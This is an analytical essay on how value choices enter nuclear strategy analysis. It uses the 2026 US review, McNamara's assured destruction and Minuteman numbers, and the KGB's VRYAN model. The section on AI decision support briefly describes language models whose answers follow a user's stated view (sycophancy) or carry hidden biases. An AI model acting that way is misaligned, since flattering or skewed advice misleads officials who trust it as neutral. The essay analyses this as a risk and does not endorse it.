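# AI in Nuclear Strategy Analysis and the Appearance of Objectivity

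## How nuclear strategy is analysed and where political choices enter

Nuclear strategy analysis compares ways to build, aim, threaten and use nuclear weapons. Governments have long done it with calculations, computer models and war games, in which players act out an imagined conflict, and they are now adding artificial intelligence (AI). The results help officials choose among plans that nobody can try out. They can also create an appearance of objectivity, in which a conclusion seems to follow from evidence or calculation alone when it depends on a choice of values or assumptions.

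A review under way in the United States in 2026 shows how early a political choice can enter the analysis. On 5 August Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, told a conference in Omaha that the review would examine "rationally employable, limited options" with a chance of "favorably managing escalation", according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). The phrase probably refers to more tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields than strategic ones and are meant for the battlefield. Colby's wording presumes that a nuclear exchange has a fair chance of staying small. If an analyst or an AI system then ranks ten limited options, even a careful ranking cannot show that limited nuclear war stays limited, because that assumption was part of the instructions.

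Others start from different premises. Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley wrote to the defense secretary in November that weapons leaders see as more "usable" make catastrophic war more likely, according to Wilkins's *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Supporters of a larger arsenal believe that threats of limited use are credible only if the country making them would also win a larger exchange. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) calls that orthodoxy "as untested an approach to nuclear risk-taking as any". The association campaigns for arms control, but this point is hard to dispute. Colby stated his premise openly, but outsiders may never learn whether analysts tested it, because the Pentagon does not plan to publish the review, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding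 options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026).

### What a nuclear strategy has to settle

A nuclear strategy must specify how many weapons a country needs, what it aims them at, and when it would threaten or use them. These choices depend on one another. For example, a government that adopts damage limitation, the mission of destroying or disabling an enemy's nuclear forces before they can do harm, must aim at the opponent's missiles, so it needs more weapons whenever the opponent builds more. The combined number of such targets in Russia and China is now growing, and the Biden administration put off deciding whether to enlarge the deployed US force to match. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told Breaking Defense that the new emphasis on regional weapons suggests the US will not do so, at least in the short term.

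None of these answers can be checked against experience, because nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other. The only nuclear attacks in war came in 1945, when the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons. The decades since then are weak evidence for any one explanation, because peace could have lasted because arsenals were large, would have lasted with small ones too, or was a matter of luck.

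Engineers can measure some of the physical inputs. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, which examines a US military instruction on weapons testing, explains that test results yield estimates of reliability (the probability that a warhead detonates where it should, leaving aside enemy action) and of accuracy (the radius within which half the warheads should land). Tests can't measure the probability that a leader who has just lost an airbase to a nuclear weapon will choose not to escalate further. The essay *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* notes that with machine learning, the kind of AI that derives its rules from data, people can recognise a bad output only if they have some "ground truth" to test it against. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can check a forecast the next day, an adviser on nuclear strategy may never learn whether their advice was right.

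### From political guidance to a leader's options

In the United States, political choices reach the nuclear war plan in four steps, according to *Strategic Weapons* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The President defines the purpose of nuclear weapons and typically lists potential adversaries and the categories of target to threaten. The Secretary of Defense turns this into planning scenarios, objectives and a policy for selecting targets. The 1991 edition also includes "basic planning assumptions" among the Secretary's contributions. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, adds detail for the planners, including damage criteria, which specify what it takes to put a target out of action. Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, then writes the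 plan.

Its planners pick installations from a Defense Intelligence Agency database and set an aimpoint for each. Next they assign a land-based missile, a submarine missile or a bomber, balancing the guidance against technical data and their own analysis. Last, they plan in detail how to carry out each attack option, both from normal daily readiness and from higher alert. The Joint Staff and the military services review the result, and the President receives a range of options. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication (AFDP) 3-72 Nuclear Operations* (2020) warns that subordinate commanders have "very little flexibility" to adjust a nuclear plan as they execute it.

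In a 2024 report to Congress, the Department of Defense wrote that presidential guidance directly informs the options the department develops and sets requirements that shape the weapons the country keeps. Colby has described the 2026 review as partly a fresh look at this guidance, so the review's premises would affect the guidance first, and then the options and weapons that follow from it.

Turning presidential guidance into war plans takes years. When GAO reported in July 2012, the presidential guidance in force dated from 2002 and the Chairman's from 2004. More than three years into office, President Obama therefore had options based on his predecessor's decisions about whom to target and in which circumstances. The Department of Defense (2021) expected to finish working the guidance of April 2019 into its plans in 2022, after a change of president. GAO's evidence is stronger on the order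 of the steps than on the content of the guidance and plans, because the department withheld the guidance documents and the war plan from the auditors. They had to rely on interviews and on briefings and papers that officials prepared for them.

### Where AI fits

All of this runs on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): the people, procedures and equipment for warning, planning, deciding and ordering nuclear use. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, divide the US version into personnel, procedures, facilities, equipment and communications, and cite an estimate of more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, takes a list of its functions from the government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review:

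- detecting an attack, warning of it and working out what kind it is;
- adapting nuclear plans;
- connecting the President with advisers for a decision;
- receiving and executing the President's orders;
- managing and directing the forces.

The whole arrangement has to satisfy what Hays calls the "always/never rule", which requires that the weapons always work as the President orders and never work without that order.

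AI can support warning, planning or launch, and these uses raise different problems. In warning, software turns sensor readings into a picture of what is happening. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 sensors for the command that watches North American airspace. Mistakes here can be catastrophic, but a warning is a factual claim that other evidence can contradict. In November 1979, a training tape got into a live US warning computer and produced a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI with only the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack. Someone had to check evidence from outside that data to identify the error, and such evidence was available.

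The usual tool for planning and analysis is a decision-support system, software that gives people assessments, forecasts or options but does not itself act. Saltini and colleagues describe command-centre programs that set out options and their consequences when time is short, and others that let commanders run "what-if" scenarios. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, expects AI to supply both decision-support tools and war-gaming systems. A large language model, an AI system trained on text to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language, could draft the options, play the adversary or summarise a war game for a minister. It is not publicly known which governments use AI for which of these tasks.

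*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* finds no serious proposal to let a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and several governments have pledged to keep that decision with humans. It is less clear whether the pledges cover the software that prepares a recommendation. That software matters most to the appearance of objectivity, because its output is a judgment that may never be tested against real events.

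### Four points of entry

A political choice can enter an analysis through its goal, its assumptions, its measure of merit, or the selection and presentation of its results.

Analysts cannot rank strategies until someone decides what the strategies should achieve. In the May speech *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, Colby (2026) asked how the United States could defend critical interests while keeping the costs and risks "rationally proportionate" to what Americans have at stake. That goal is reasonable, but it is also a value judgment, and it favours limited options before anyone has compared weapons.

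Analysts of nuclear strategy rely on assumptions where they lack data. A war game might assume that an adversary will answer a small nuclear strike with another small one. If its designers instead assume a one-in-three chance of an all-out response, launching the small strike may look reckless rather than prudent.

The measure of merit is the quantity by which an analysis ranks strategies or forces, such as the share of industry destroyed. The Nautilus Institute identifies damage expectancy as the central measure of effects when the US military assesses its war plans. In simplified form, it is the probability that a warhead arrives and detonates, multiplied by the probability that it then destroys the target. With an invented value of 0.9 for each:

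- one warhead gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81;
- two warheads on the same target, if they fail independently, give 1 − (1 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.96.

Suppose that hitting 200 targets takes 200 warheads if the required damage expectancy is 0.8, and 400 if it is 0.9. Both calculations are correct, but the size of the arsenal depends on the threshold someone chose. Damage expectancy also leaves out considerations such as fallout over a neutral neighbour or the chance that the adversary fires back.

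Political choices also enter when the analysis is briefed to officials. An analyst may run forty cases and show three. A planner may present a favoured option between one that does too little and one that would be catastrophic, so that it looks moderate. Colby's Omaha remarks contrasted "credible", "rational" tactical options with strategic ones that could end in catastrophe. Describing the options this way partly makes the choice for the official who hears them.

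The standard way to find out which choices matter is sensitivity analysis, which means rerunning an analysis with different assumptions to see whether its conclusion changes. In the warhead example, raising both probabilities from 0.9 to 0.95 lifts the single-warhead figure to just over 0.90. One warhead per target then meets the stricter standard, so the requirement drops from 400 back to 200. A minister told only that 400 are needed would want to know this. However, the method tests only the assumptions that someone thinks to vary, and it cannot show which value is true.

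### Three routes to a false appearance of objectivity

The same misleading result can come about in different ways, and each leaves its own kind of evidence.

Justifying analysis is analysis ordered or selected to support a strategy already chosen. Proof comes mostly from records showing that the decision came before the study meant to inform it, that analysts were told to arrive at a particular figure, or that they completed unfavourable runs and left them out. A study's agreement with a policy proves little by itself, since a good study may support a policy too.

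A built-in premise is a contestable assumption placed in a model before it runs, which its output then seems to confirm. This can happen without dishonesty. An investigator would look for the premise in the model's inputs, rules or code, change it, and see whether the conclusion still holds. The investigator would also need to show that people presented the conclusion as a finding of the model. The public record of the 2026 review provides only part of this evidence. Colby's remarks show that a premise was in place early, but not that anyone ordered a study to fit it or what the analysts did with the premise.

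The third route, model tendency, is specific to AI. A model tendency is a pattern in an AI model's answers that holds when the question is repeated or reordered, and it misleads users who take it for neutral judgment. Language models absorb biases from their training text, so a tendency can arise without anyone intending it. Testers can look for one by asking the same question many times, shuffling the order of the options and comparing different models. If the answers instead follow the user's own stated view, the cause is sycophancy, which is a separate fault. Testing a system through its answers matters more here than with conventional programs, which an analyst can in principle trace from input to output. A machine-learning system stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers that people generally cannot translate into rules. Showing that a tendency misled users also requires evidence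 of whether they knew about it and whether automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine, kept them from checking.

These routes can combine. For example, an official could try to justify a favourite strategy by testing several models and keeping the one whose tendency suits it.

### The case for political choice

Political choice belongs in nuclear strategy. People who answer to voters should decide how much danger a country accepts to protect an ally, and analysts cannot rank options without assuming an answer. GAO rightly counts the civilian review of guidance and war plans as oversight. If a president left the goal to the planners, they would make the political choice themselves, and the plan would be no more objective.

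There is also a good argument that explicit analysis exposes such choices better than intuition does. A leader who trusts instinct also makes assumptions about the adversary, but nobody can change one of them and see how the conclusion changes. In the warhead example, a critic can find the 0.9 standard, dispute it, and calculate that it adds 200 warheads to the requirement.

The argument works only if the critic can see the standard, so the fault to look for is concealment. Secrecy makes concealment harder to judge, because governments have good reason to hide their targets from adversaries. A classified premise does no great harm if the President and the plan's overseers know of it and know what would change without it. But concealment can be unintentional. A president whose options rest on ten-year-old guidance, as Obama's did in 2012, may never hear which of its assumptions the decision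 depends on.

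## The American standard of assured destruction, 1961 to 1969

Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, tried to base nuclear planning on explicit analysis that others could check. Before he arrived, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended forces without stating their cost, and budget officials recommended spending without stating what strategy it would support. Alain Enthoven, an economist who worked for McNamara from the start, described one result in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1968). In 1961 the Navy presented a neat calculation of how many missile submarines it needed, working back from a list of targets. The presentation did not mention the Air Force, which then commanded most of the country's strategic nuclear weapons.

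McNamara's remedy was systems analysis. Enthoven, who came from RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, ran what became the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, which asked "How much is enough?" about nuclear forces. He explained that analysts decide what they are trying to achieve, reduce that to something they can measure, and cost the full range of ways to achieve it. They then pick the option that achieves the most for a given budget or meets a given objective at the lowest cost.

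McNamara took office expecting to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but within about a month he found that the United States was ahead. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled roughly 6,000 American strategic warheads against 300 Soviet ones. The armed services still wanted more weapons. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, written in 1961, the President's military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, asked Kennedy to consider whether McNamara's program was too small, as the services thought, too big, as some of Kennedy's own staff thought, or about right.

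### How the curve flattens

McNamara's answer eventually relied on assured destruction, the ability to absorb a Soviet first strike and still destroy the Soviet Union as a society. To make this measurable, officials defined it as killing 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and destroying 50% of Soviet industry. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* gives the damage estimates that Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith published in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?* The estimates include only warheads delivered in retaliation, each equivalent to one megaton. The total of 52 million deaths and the last row below follow from their figures.

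| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million (15%) | 59% |
| 200 | about 52 million (21%) | 72% |
| Gain from the second hundred | about 15 million (6 points) | 13 points |

The second hundred warheads destroy less than a quarter as much industry as the first hundred and kill two-fifths as many people. Part of the reason is that less remains to destroy. The first hundred leave 41% of industry standing, and if the second hundred destroyed the same proportion of what was left, they would add about 24 percentage points to the damage. They add only 13, because the attacker hits the biggest concentrations first and each further warhead falls on a smaller or more scattered target.

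The population criterion is much harder to meet than the industrial one. Fewer than 100 warheads would destroy half of Soviet industry. Killing 20% of the population would take about 180, by linear interpolation between the published figures, and killing 25% would take at least 260, because each additional hundred warheads kills no more people than the previous hundred. Raising the threshold from 20% to 25%, the two ends of McNamara's range, therefore increases the number of warheads required by almost half, with no change in the damage estimates.

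Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011) that McNamara also lowered the standard, which began at 25 to 30% of the population and two-thirds of industry. At the bottom of the range, the change cut the requirement from at least 260 delivered warheads to about 180. The final range includes the 21% of the population that 200 warheads would kill. Officials may have chosen the standard by looking at where the curve flattened, which would have made the calculation almost certain to show that a force on the flat part was enough. The match alone does not prove that they did.

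### What the calculation left to judgment

A damage curve does not show when to stop buying weapons. An economist would normally stop when the next unit costs more than it is worth, but nobody could say what destroying another percentage point of Soviet industry was worth to the United States. Enthoven and Smith acknowledged this, calling the standard a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense" that the President, Congress and apparently the public had accepted.

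Deterrence depended on what Soviet leaders feared, which blast calculations could not measure. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, written in 1959, had warned that in some circumstances Soviet leaders might think it riskier to wait than to start a war that would kill 10 million of their people. Supporters of minimum deterrence held that a small force able to destroy cities was enough. Better damage estimates would not have settled that disagreement.

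The shape of the curve also depended on a choice about which targets were worth hitting. In an interview in American Heritage's *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*, Enthoven explained that extra missiles achieve little once "you've shot at everything that's worth shooting at". In a speech at Ann Arbor in June 1962, McNamara favoured aiming at Soviet forces and sparing cities. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, then asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001). William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's advisers, remembered him repeatedly asking, "What's the ceiling on this thing?"

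Damage limitation requires aiming at Soviet forces, so it sets no lasting ceiling on the size of the American arsenal. Measuring destruction in people and factories does set one, so McNamara had largely settled the argument over size by switching the analysts to that measure, before anyone drew the damage curve.

Enthoven said that assured destruction was a way to size the forces and that the war plans did not change when McNamara began to talk about it. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "We never targeted cities," though he accepted that strikes on military targets would have killed tens of millions of civilians anyway. The department was justifying the size of its arsenal by a task that, on Dougherty's account, its planners had never set out to perform.

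### Why 1,000 missiles

The best-known number from these years was 1,000, the size of the Air Force's Minuteman missile force, which was kept in underground silos. Enthoven gave a full account of the bargaining in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Alain Enthoven, 1986* (1986). The Air Force had proposed about 2,400 missiles. His office plotted targets destroyed against missiles bought and found that, given all the other US forces, buying more than about 1,000 would destroy few more targets.

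White House advisers, notably the economist Carl Kaysen, noticed that the same curve was also fairly flat between 800 and 1,000. Enthoven's side had to concede the point and replied with a political argument. The department was already phasing out 1,500 B-47 bombers and the older Atlas and Titan I missiles while Americans worried about a Soviet build-up, and they argued that it was "only reasonable to go so far".

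McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put it more bluntly in a 1988 history quoted by Arms Control Wonk. He wrote that McNamara chose a number "that Congress would find acceptably large" and that McNamara himself could not show to be strategically necessary. Bundy added that the other politically important options were the Air Force's, which ranged from 2,400 to 10,000 missiles. Kaufmann's 1996 claim was more damaging because it concerned the standard itself. He called assured destruction "a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily" and a "white lie".

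All three men were recalling events they had taken part in two decades or more earlier. But their accounts are consistent, and documents from 1961 support the order of events they give. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 2* summarised McNamara's case for his missile program. McNamara wanted to avoid both "minimum deterrence" and a "full first strike capability", partly so that the United States could hit military targets if deterrence failed. General Curtis LeMay (1961) had already complained, in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, that the cuts were unjustified and that the posture looked much like the minimum deterrence McNamara said he rejected. The dispute over numbers was therefore well under way before the Ann Arbor speech, and Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the percentages to the speech's aftermath.

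The percentages do not explain the size of the force either. McNamara's staff wanted the bombers, the land-based missiles and the submarine missiles each to be able to deliver the equivalent of 400 megatons, for a total of 1,200, or six times the 200 that would kill 21% of the population. Any one of the three alone would have been far out on the flat part of the curve, and buying all three at that level was a further judgment. There is a reasonable case for this redundancy, because a Soviet attack might catch the bombers on the ground or an unforeseen fault might disable the submarines.

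If Kaufmann is right, the standard was at least partly justifying analysis, since officials adopted it to defend a limit they already wanted. The evidence that the missile curve was also justifying analysis is weaker. None of the three men reports that McNamara ordered the Systems Analysis Office to arrive at 1,000, or that anyone hid an unwelcome result, and the White House could see enough of the curve to use it against him. The curve was a good reason to refuse 2,400 missiles, at least for anyone who accepted its measure of merit, but it gave no reason to prefer 1,000 to 800. The expected reaction in Congress seems to have decided that choice.

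### The case for the analysts

In December 1968, while still in office, Enthoven said that problems like these have no best answer and that analysis should be "the servant of judgment". He was reluctant to call the work "scientific" because people might take it as authoritative. His staff often used sensitivity analysis, trying a low, a high and a most likely figure for an unknown value, and left the Secretary to judge which to believe.

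This approach did well in the dispute over whether to build defences against Soviet missiles. The Army based its case on the official intelligence projections of Soviet forces, which seemed unobjectionable. But the intelligence agencies had assumed in their projections that the United States would have no such defences. The Army's calculation therefore depended on the assumption that the Soviet Union would not respond to American defences, and nobody had pointed this out.

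McNamara told Enthoven and the Secretary of the Army to go through the calculations together and write down where they disagreed and how much each disagreement mattered. One long-running argument, over a scheme called "preferential defence" that would give up some cities at the last minute to save others, turned out to matter little. Nearly all the difference came from the Soviet response, which few people had thought about. Enthoven told the American Archive of Public Broadcasting that a system costing $40 billion might save tens of millions of lives if the Soviet Union did nothing, but that Soviet countermeasures costing about $5 billion would cancel the benefit. He did not think anyone could calculate the probability of such a response. The analysis had identified this as the main question, but McNamara still had to judge it himself.

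This kind of analysis also restrained larger demands. In 1968 the Joint Chiefs agreed on a set of forces that would have cost $110 billion, compared with the roughly $80 billion the department had asked Congress for the year before. Enthoven said that the Air Force fought for its B-70 bomber mainly with political power, but he was not a neutral witness, and the officers had a coherent rationale. They wanted to destroy the forces that could hurt the United States, and a bigger arsenal was as logical for that goal as McNamara's was for his. But they had no rule for when to stop adding weapons, and it was fair of McNamara to ask for one.

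The premise was public, and people debated McNamara's figures at the time, since he repeated them in his annual statements to Congress. But the numbers stayed in use longer than the caveats did. The strategist Keith Payne complained in a 2012 paper for Brookings that the formula shaped official assessments well into the 1980s and that a generation of officials learned from it. They could use it to answer the question of how much is enough with "apparent mathematical precision". Kennedy's advisers had argued over the numbers and knew how uncertain they were, so the appearance of objectivity probably misled later users more than it misled them.

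### Critics of quantified defence analysis

By the mid-1970s some of the sharpest criticism of these methods was coming from RAND, where many of the methods had started. In *A Critical Assessment of Quantitative Methodology as a Policy Analysis Tool*, Ralph Strauch called a problem "squishy" if no mathematical formulation captures it unambiguously. A formulation of such a problem may look solid but does not hold up under scrutiny. An analyst has to turn the real problem into a formal one, do the mathematics, and then interpret the result, and only the middle step is purely mathematical. "How much force will deter the Soviet Union?" is a squishy question, while "How many warheads will kill a fifth of the population?" is much less so, but someone still has to judge how the answer to the second bears on the first.

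Strauch also distinguished between an objective analyst, who has an open mind, and an objective conclusion, which rests on fact and logic regardless of who reached it. The two usually occur together in the natural sciences. In policy, an analyst with a completely open mind may still reach a conclusion that depends on personal judgment, and Strauch thought that presenting it as independent of the analyst was itself a severe form of prejudice.

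He advised treating the model of a squishy problem as a perspective that prompts people to use what else they know, not as a surrogate for the problem. The review of missile defence used its calculations as a perspective. Later modellers were more ambitious. A Soviet program scored the strategic balance, and a RAND war game automated the players.

J. A. Stockfisch's *Models, Data, and War* (1975) examined the data used in models of conventional war. Many of these models relied on firepower scores, which rate each weapon so that analysts can total a unit's strength and compare armies. To add tanks to infantry and aircraft, someone must decide what each is worth relative to the others, and Stockfisch found that nobody knew enough about war to do so. Adding the scores into a single figure hid that guess. He also found that one organisation's untested model output could become another's input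 data, so that a guess came to be treated as fact. He recommended asking of any number whether it came from a model or a measurement, whether anyone had tested the model, and whose judgment had filled the gaps.

A year later Stockfisch (1976), in *Incentives and Information Quality in Defense Management*, asked why the quality was so poor. He argued that the military services and other agencies were fighting over budgets and used studies to press their claims. Quantitative method had become "a tool of advocacy", and rival users could draw widely different conclusions from it with "superficially equal objectivity". He put much of the blame on the officials who demanded such studies. His diagnosis also fits Kaufmann's story well, since the Secretary's own staff used a number for advocacy. Stockfisch wanted to give each service a fixed budget and more freedom within it, so that it had less to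 gain from distorting information. Enthoven, by contrast, had trusted an independent staff that answered to the Secretary.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), as it was then called, took up both men's arguments and Stockfisch's title. After reviewing more than 900 reports and articles, GAO warned in *Models, Data, and War* (1980) that defence analyses could look scientific without having undergone the normal tests of science. Analysts with the same knowledge of a squishy problem could build plausible models that led to very different conclusions, and nobody could verify or refute any of them. The report urged Congress to insist that studies state their assumptions openly. The Defense Department replied that its existing arrangements were satisfactory. A decade later, in another RAND paper, *The Base of Sand Problem*, Davis and Blumenthal still called the department's approach to combat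 models "fatally flawed".

Stockfisch and the GAO dealt mainly with conventional ground and air forces, so their findings do not apply directly to assured destruction. The nuclear calculation was sounder in one respect, because weapons tests had provided data on blast, whereas firepower scores rested on very little testing. But unlike students of conventional war, nuclear analysts had no comparable past battles to consult.

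In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, James Hodges (1991) asked what such calculations are still good for. He called a model bad if data contradict it, if it is grossly implausible in some respect, or if nobody has been able to test it, and he counted most military combat models as bad. Bad models can still condense data, help to run a management system that people judge by its results, support certain arguments, prompt ideas, illustrate a proposal, or train people. A RAND colleague defended nuclear exchange models, which calculate the results of attacks by each side, as a kind of bookkeeping. Hodges accepted this only for the inputs. He wrote that getting from inputs to outputs requires assertions about nuclear combat that mostly lack evidence.

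One of Hodges's legitimate uses suits the Minuteman case well. If a policy comes out ahead under assumptions tilted against it, it should do even better in reality. According to Krepon, McNamara's original standard counted only deaths from immediate effects. If the published estimates did the same, they understate what 200 warheads would do, and correcting them strengthens the case against 2,400 missiles. The same reasoning cannot show that 1,000 was the right number. Hodges drew this distinction for a RAND combat simulation, which he said analysts could use to reject exotic weapons but not to conclude that they were worth buying.

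Hodges was less forgiving of using computer models to get numbers accepted. A RAND manager had argued that some decisions require a specific figure, such as the ratio of American to Soviet cuts in an arms treaty, and that using a model to produce it does no harm if nobody would accept the figure otherwise. Hodges granted that this might be necessary to persuade people, but thought it hid the real basis of the number.

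## The Soviet computer model that scored the risk of attack

McNamara's analysts had calculated how much damage the United States could do after absorbing an attack. In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, built a computer model to estimate how far the Soviet Union could fall behind the United States before the Americans might be tempted to attack. It put the model into use in 1979 under the name VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack".

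The fullest public account of the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government partly declassified in 2015. The Board read hundreds of documents and interviewed American and British officials. Outsiders cannot check the report's figures because the Board never saw the model's data and censors have removed passages that would identify many of the report's sources.

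### How the KGB produced the score

In the late 1970s the KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top committee, that it could no longer assess the balance with the United States without a computer model. The Politburo approved the project, and military and economic specialists built a database of about 40,000 elements, each with its own weight. Some 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo received a monthly report.

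The model combined all this into a single number. The specialists set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and measured Soviet power on the same scale.

| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The score by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

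Some KGB officers had at first expected technological progress to raise the score. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The declassified text also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks. Censors blacked out the words that introduce this claim, so readers cannot tell who made it. The Board found no sign that the model was part of any military plan, or that the Politburo had contingency plans based on it.

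### The premise behind the thresholds

The score measured relative power, but the KGB read it as a measure of danger. Its analysts worked on the premise that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. That premise was built into the model's thresholds, so new data could not correct it. When the score dropped to 45, an attack seemed more likely, although the data entered into the computer covered things like budgets and weapons, not American intentions.

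The KGB could have used history to test the premise that superiority leads to attack. McNamara recalled that in 1961 the Soviet Union had 300 warheads and the United States had 6,000. The Soviet Union would have scored 5 on those numbers, yet the Americans did not attack. One case does not refute the premise, especially as the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in reply, but it is a good reason to doubt it.

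The choice of factors was also contestable. They were reportedly based on what Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. Labour and raw materials mattered in that war because it lasted for years, which gave governments time to turn them into weapons, but a nuclear exchange could be over in hours. A country's protection from a first strike depends mainly on how many of its warheads would survive and reach their targets, and a country with a weak economy may have plenty of these.

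American computer simulations that approximated VRYAN suggested that after a surprise attack Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. The Board took this as a sign of how vulnerable Soviet planners may have felt. But a quarter of 6,100 is about 1,500 warheads, and McNamara's analysts had estimated that 200 one-megaton warheads would kill a fifth of the Soviet population. Many Soviet warheads were smaller than one megaton, and the target country was different, but the Soviet force would probably have been ample by the American measure even though it fell far short by the Soviet one.

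### How weights move the score

An invented example shows how much a model's score depends on its weights. Suppose a model has only two factors, and the Soviet Union scores 80 for military strength and 40 for economic strength, while the United States scores 100 for both.

- With equal weights, the total is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60, which the KGB would have called safe.
- With 20% on military strength and 80% on the economy, it is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48, which is close to the critical threshold.

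Now suppose the economic score falls from 40 to 30 and nothing else changes. The equally weighted total drops to 55, which is a disappointment, but the other total drops to exactly 40, which is an emergency.

Choosing between the two sets of weights requires a judgment about what kind of war to expect. Someone who expects a long war like that of 1941 to 1945 has reason to weight the economy heavily, but someone who expects a short nuclear war does not. In a two-factor model, a Politburo member could see this choice and argue about it. With 40,000 weights, they would have had to rely on the specialists or ask them to rerun the model with other weights. It is not publicly known whether anyone asked for a rerun.

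Soviet military specialists knew that such scores depend on the method. Levy (1992), in *Soviet Strategic Nuclear Measures of Effectiveness*, a study for RAND, found four ways of comparing the two countries' nuclear forces in Soviet writings:

- counting weapons of similar types;
- comparing their explosive power, expressed as an equivalent quantity of TNT;
- combining explosive power with factors for the quality of the missiles and aircraft, a method that General I. I. Anureyev published in 1967;
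- calculating how much damage the weapons would do to particular targets.

These methods can rank forces differently. A large but inaccurate warhead scores well on explosive power but may fail to destroy a missile in a hardened silo, and the United States had about 900 of those silos by the mid-1960s. Nobody in the West knew for certain which method the Soviet General Staff used, but Levy thought it was most likely the fourth, and that simple counts remained common because they were familiar.

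A 1970 Soviet textbook said it was "obviously impossible" to find one universal criterion. Other Soviet authors pointed out that the United States was not winning in Vietnam despite having more and better weapons than its enemy. All four methods compare only nuclear forces, whereas VRYAN also covered economics and politics, where there is even less agreement on what to count.

Levy also describes a difference in vocabulary that may explain VRYAN's thresholds. Western analysts spoke of a "measure" of effectiveness, while Soviet analysts spoke of a "criterion", which includes an acceptable level. Soviet specialists compiled books of these levels for different kinds of combat. The thresholds of 40, 60 and 70 look like the same practice applied to national survival, although the KGB had no past cases from which to derive the 40.

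An official 1983 Soviet military dictionary nevertheless defined the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the balance of strength, as an "objective indicator". The Board suspected that a seemingly scientific computer model particularly appealed to the Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers. That is plausible but is a guess about their psychology.

### Looking for signs of attack

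In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the KGB's chairman, told a conference of its officers that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. The KGB then ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of one. Historians usually call this search Operation RYAN, while the Board uses VRYAN for both the search and the model. Andropov gave a special KGB institute only until November to work out what officers should look for, although it asked for more time. Some field officers thought the resulting instructions were poorly conceived.

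The instructions covered banks, post offices, slaughterhouses, the flow of gold on Wall Street and the movement of rare paintings, as well as government and military activity. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing.

According to the Board, one officer in London passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors because Moscow had asked for evidence of blood drives. Moscow singled out the report as especially interesting. In March 1984 the London station sent a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise that officers had read about in a British newspaper. Most of the station's officers had grown sceptical of the effort, but they sent what they could find, usually without context or precise sources. The Board called the result a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which the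 leaders' fear led to more reports, which made them more afraid.

A blood drive is evidence of a coming war only if blood drives are more common before a war than in an ordinary month. To judge that, Moscow needed to know how many Britain normally held. But the reports it received depended largely on how hard its officers had looked, and they were looking because their leaders already feared an attack. The fortnightly reports of "nothing found" could have helped Moscow establish what was normal, but the London station often failed to send them.

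The KGB could also treat contrary evidence as support for the premise. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents records of the Stasi, the East German security service, which worked with the KGB on the search. Both services had agents at NATO headquarters and knew that the alliance's crisis procedures were meant to give warning of an attack from the East. They decided that NATO could use the same procedures to launch its own attack, so even defensive preparations could count as a sign of aggression.

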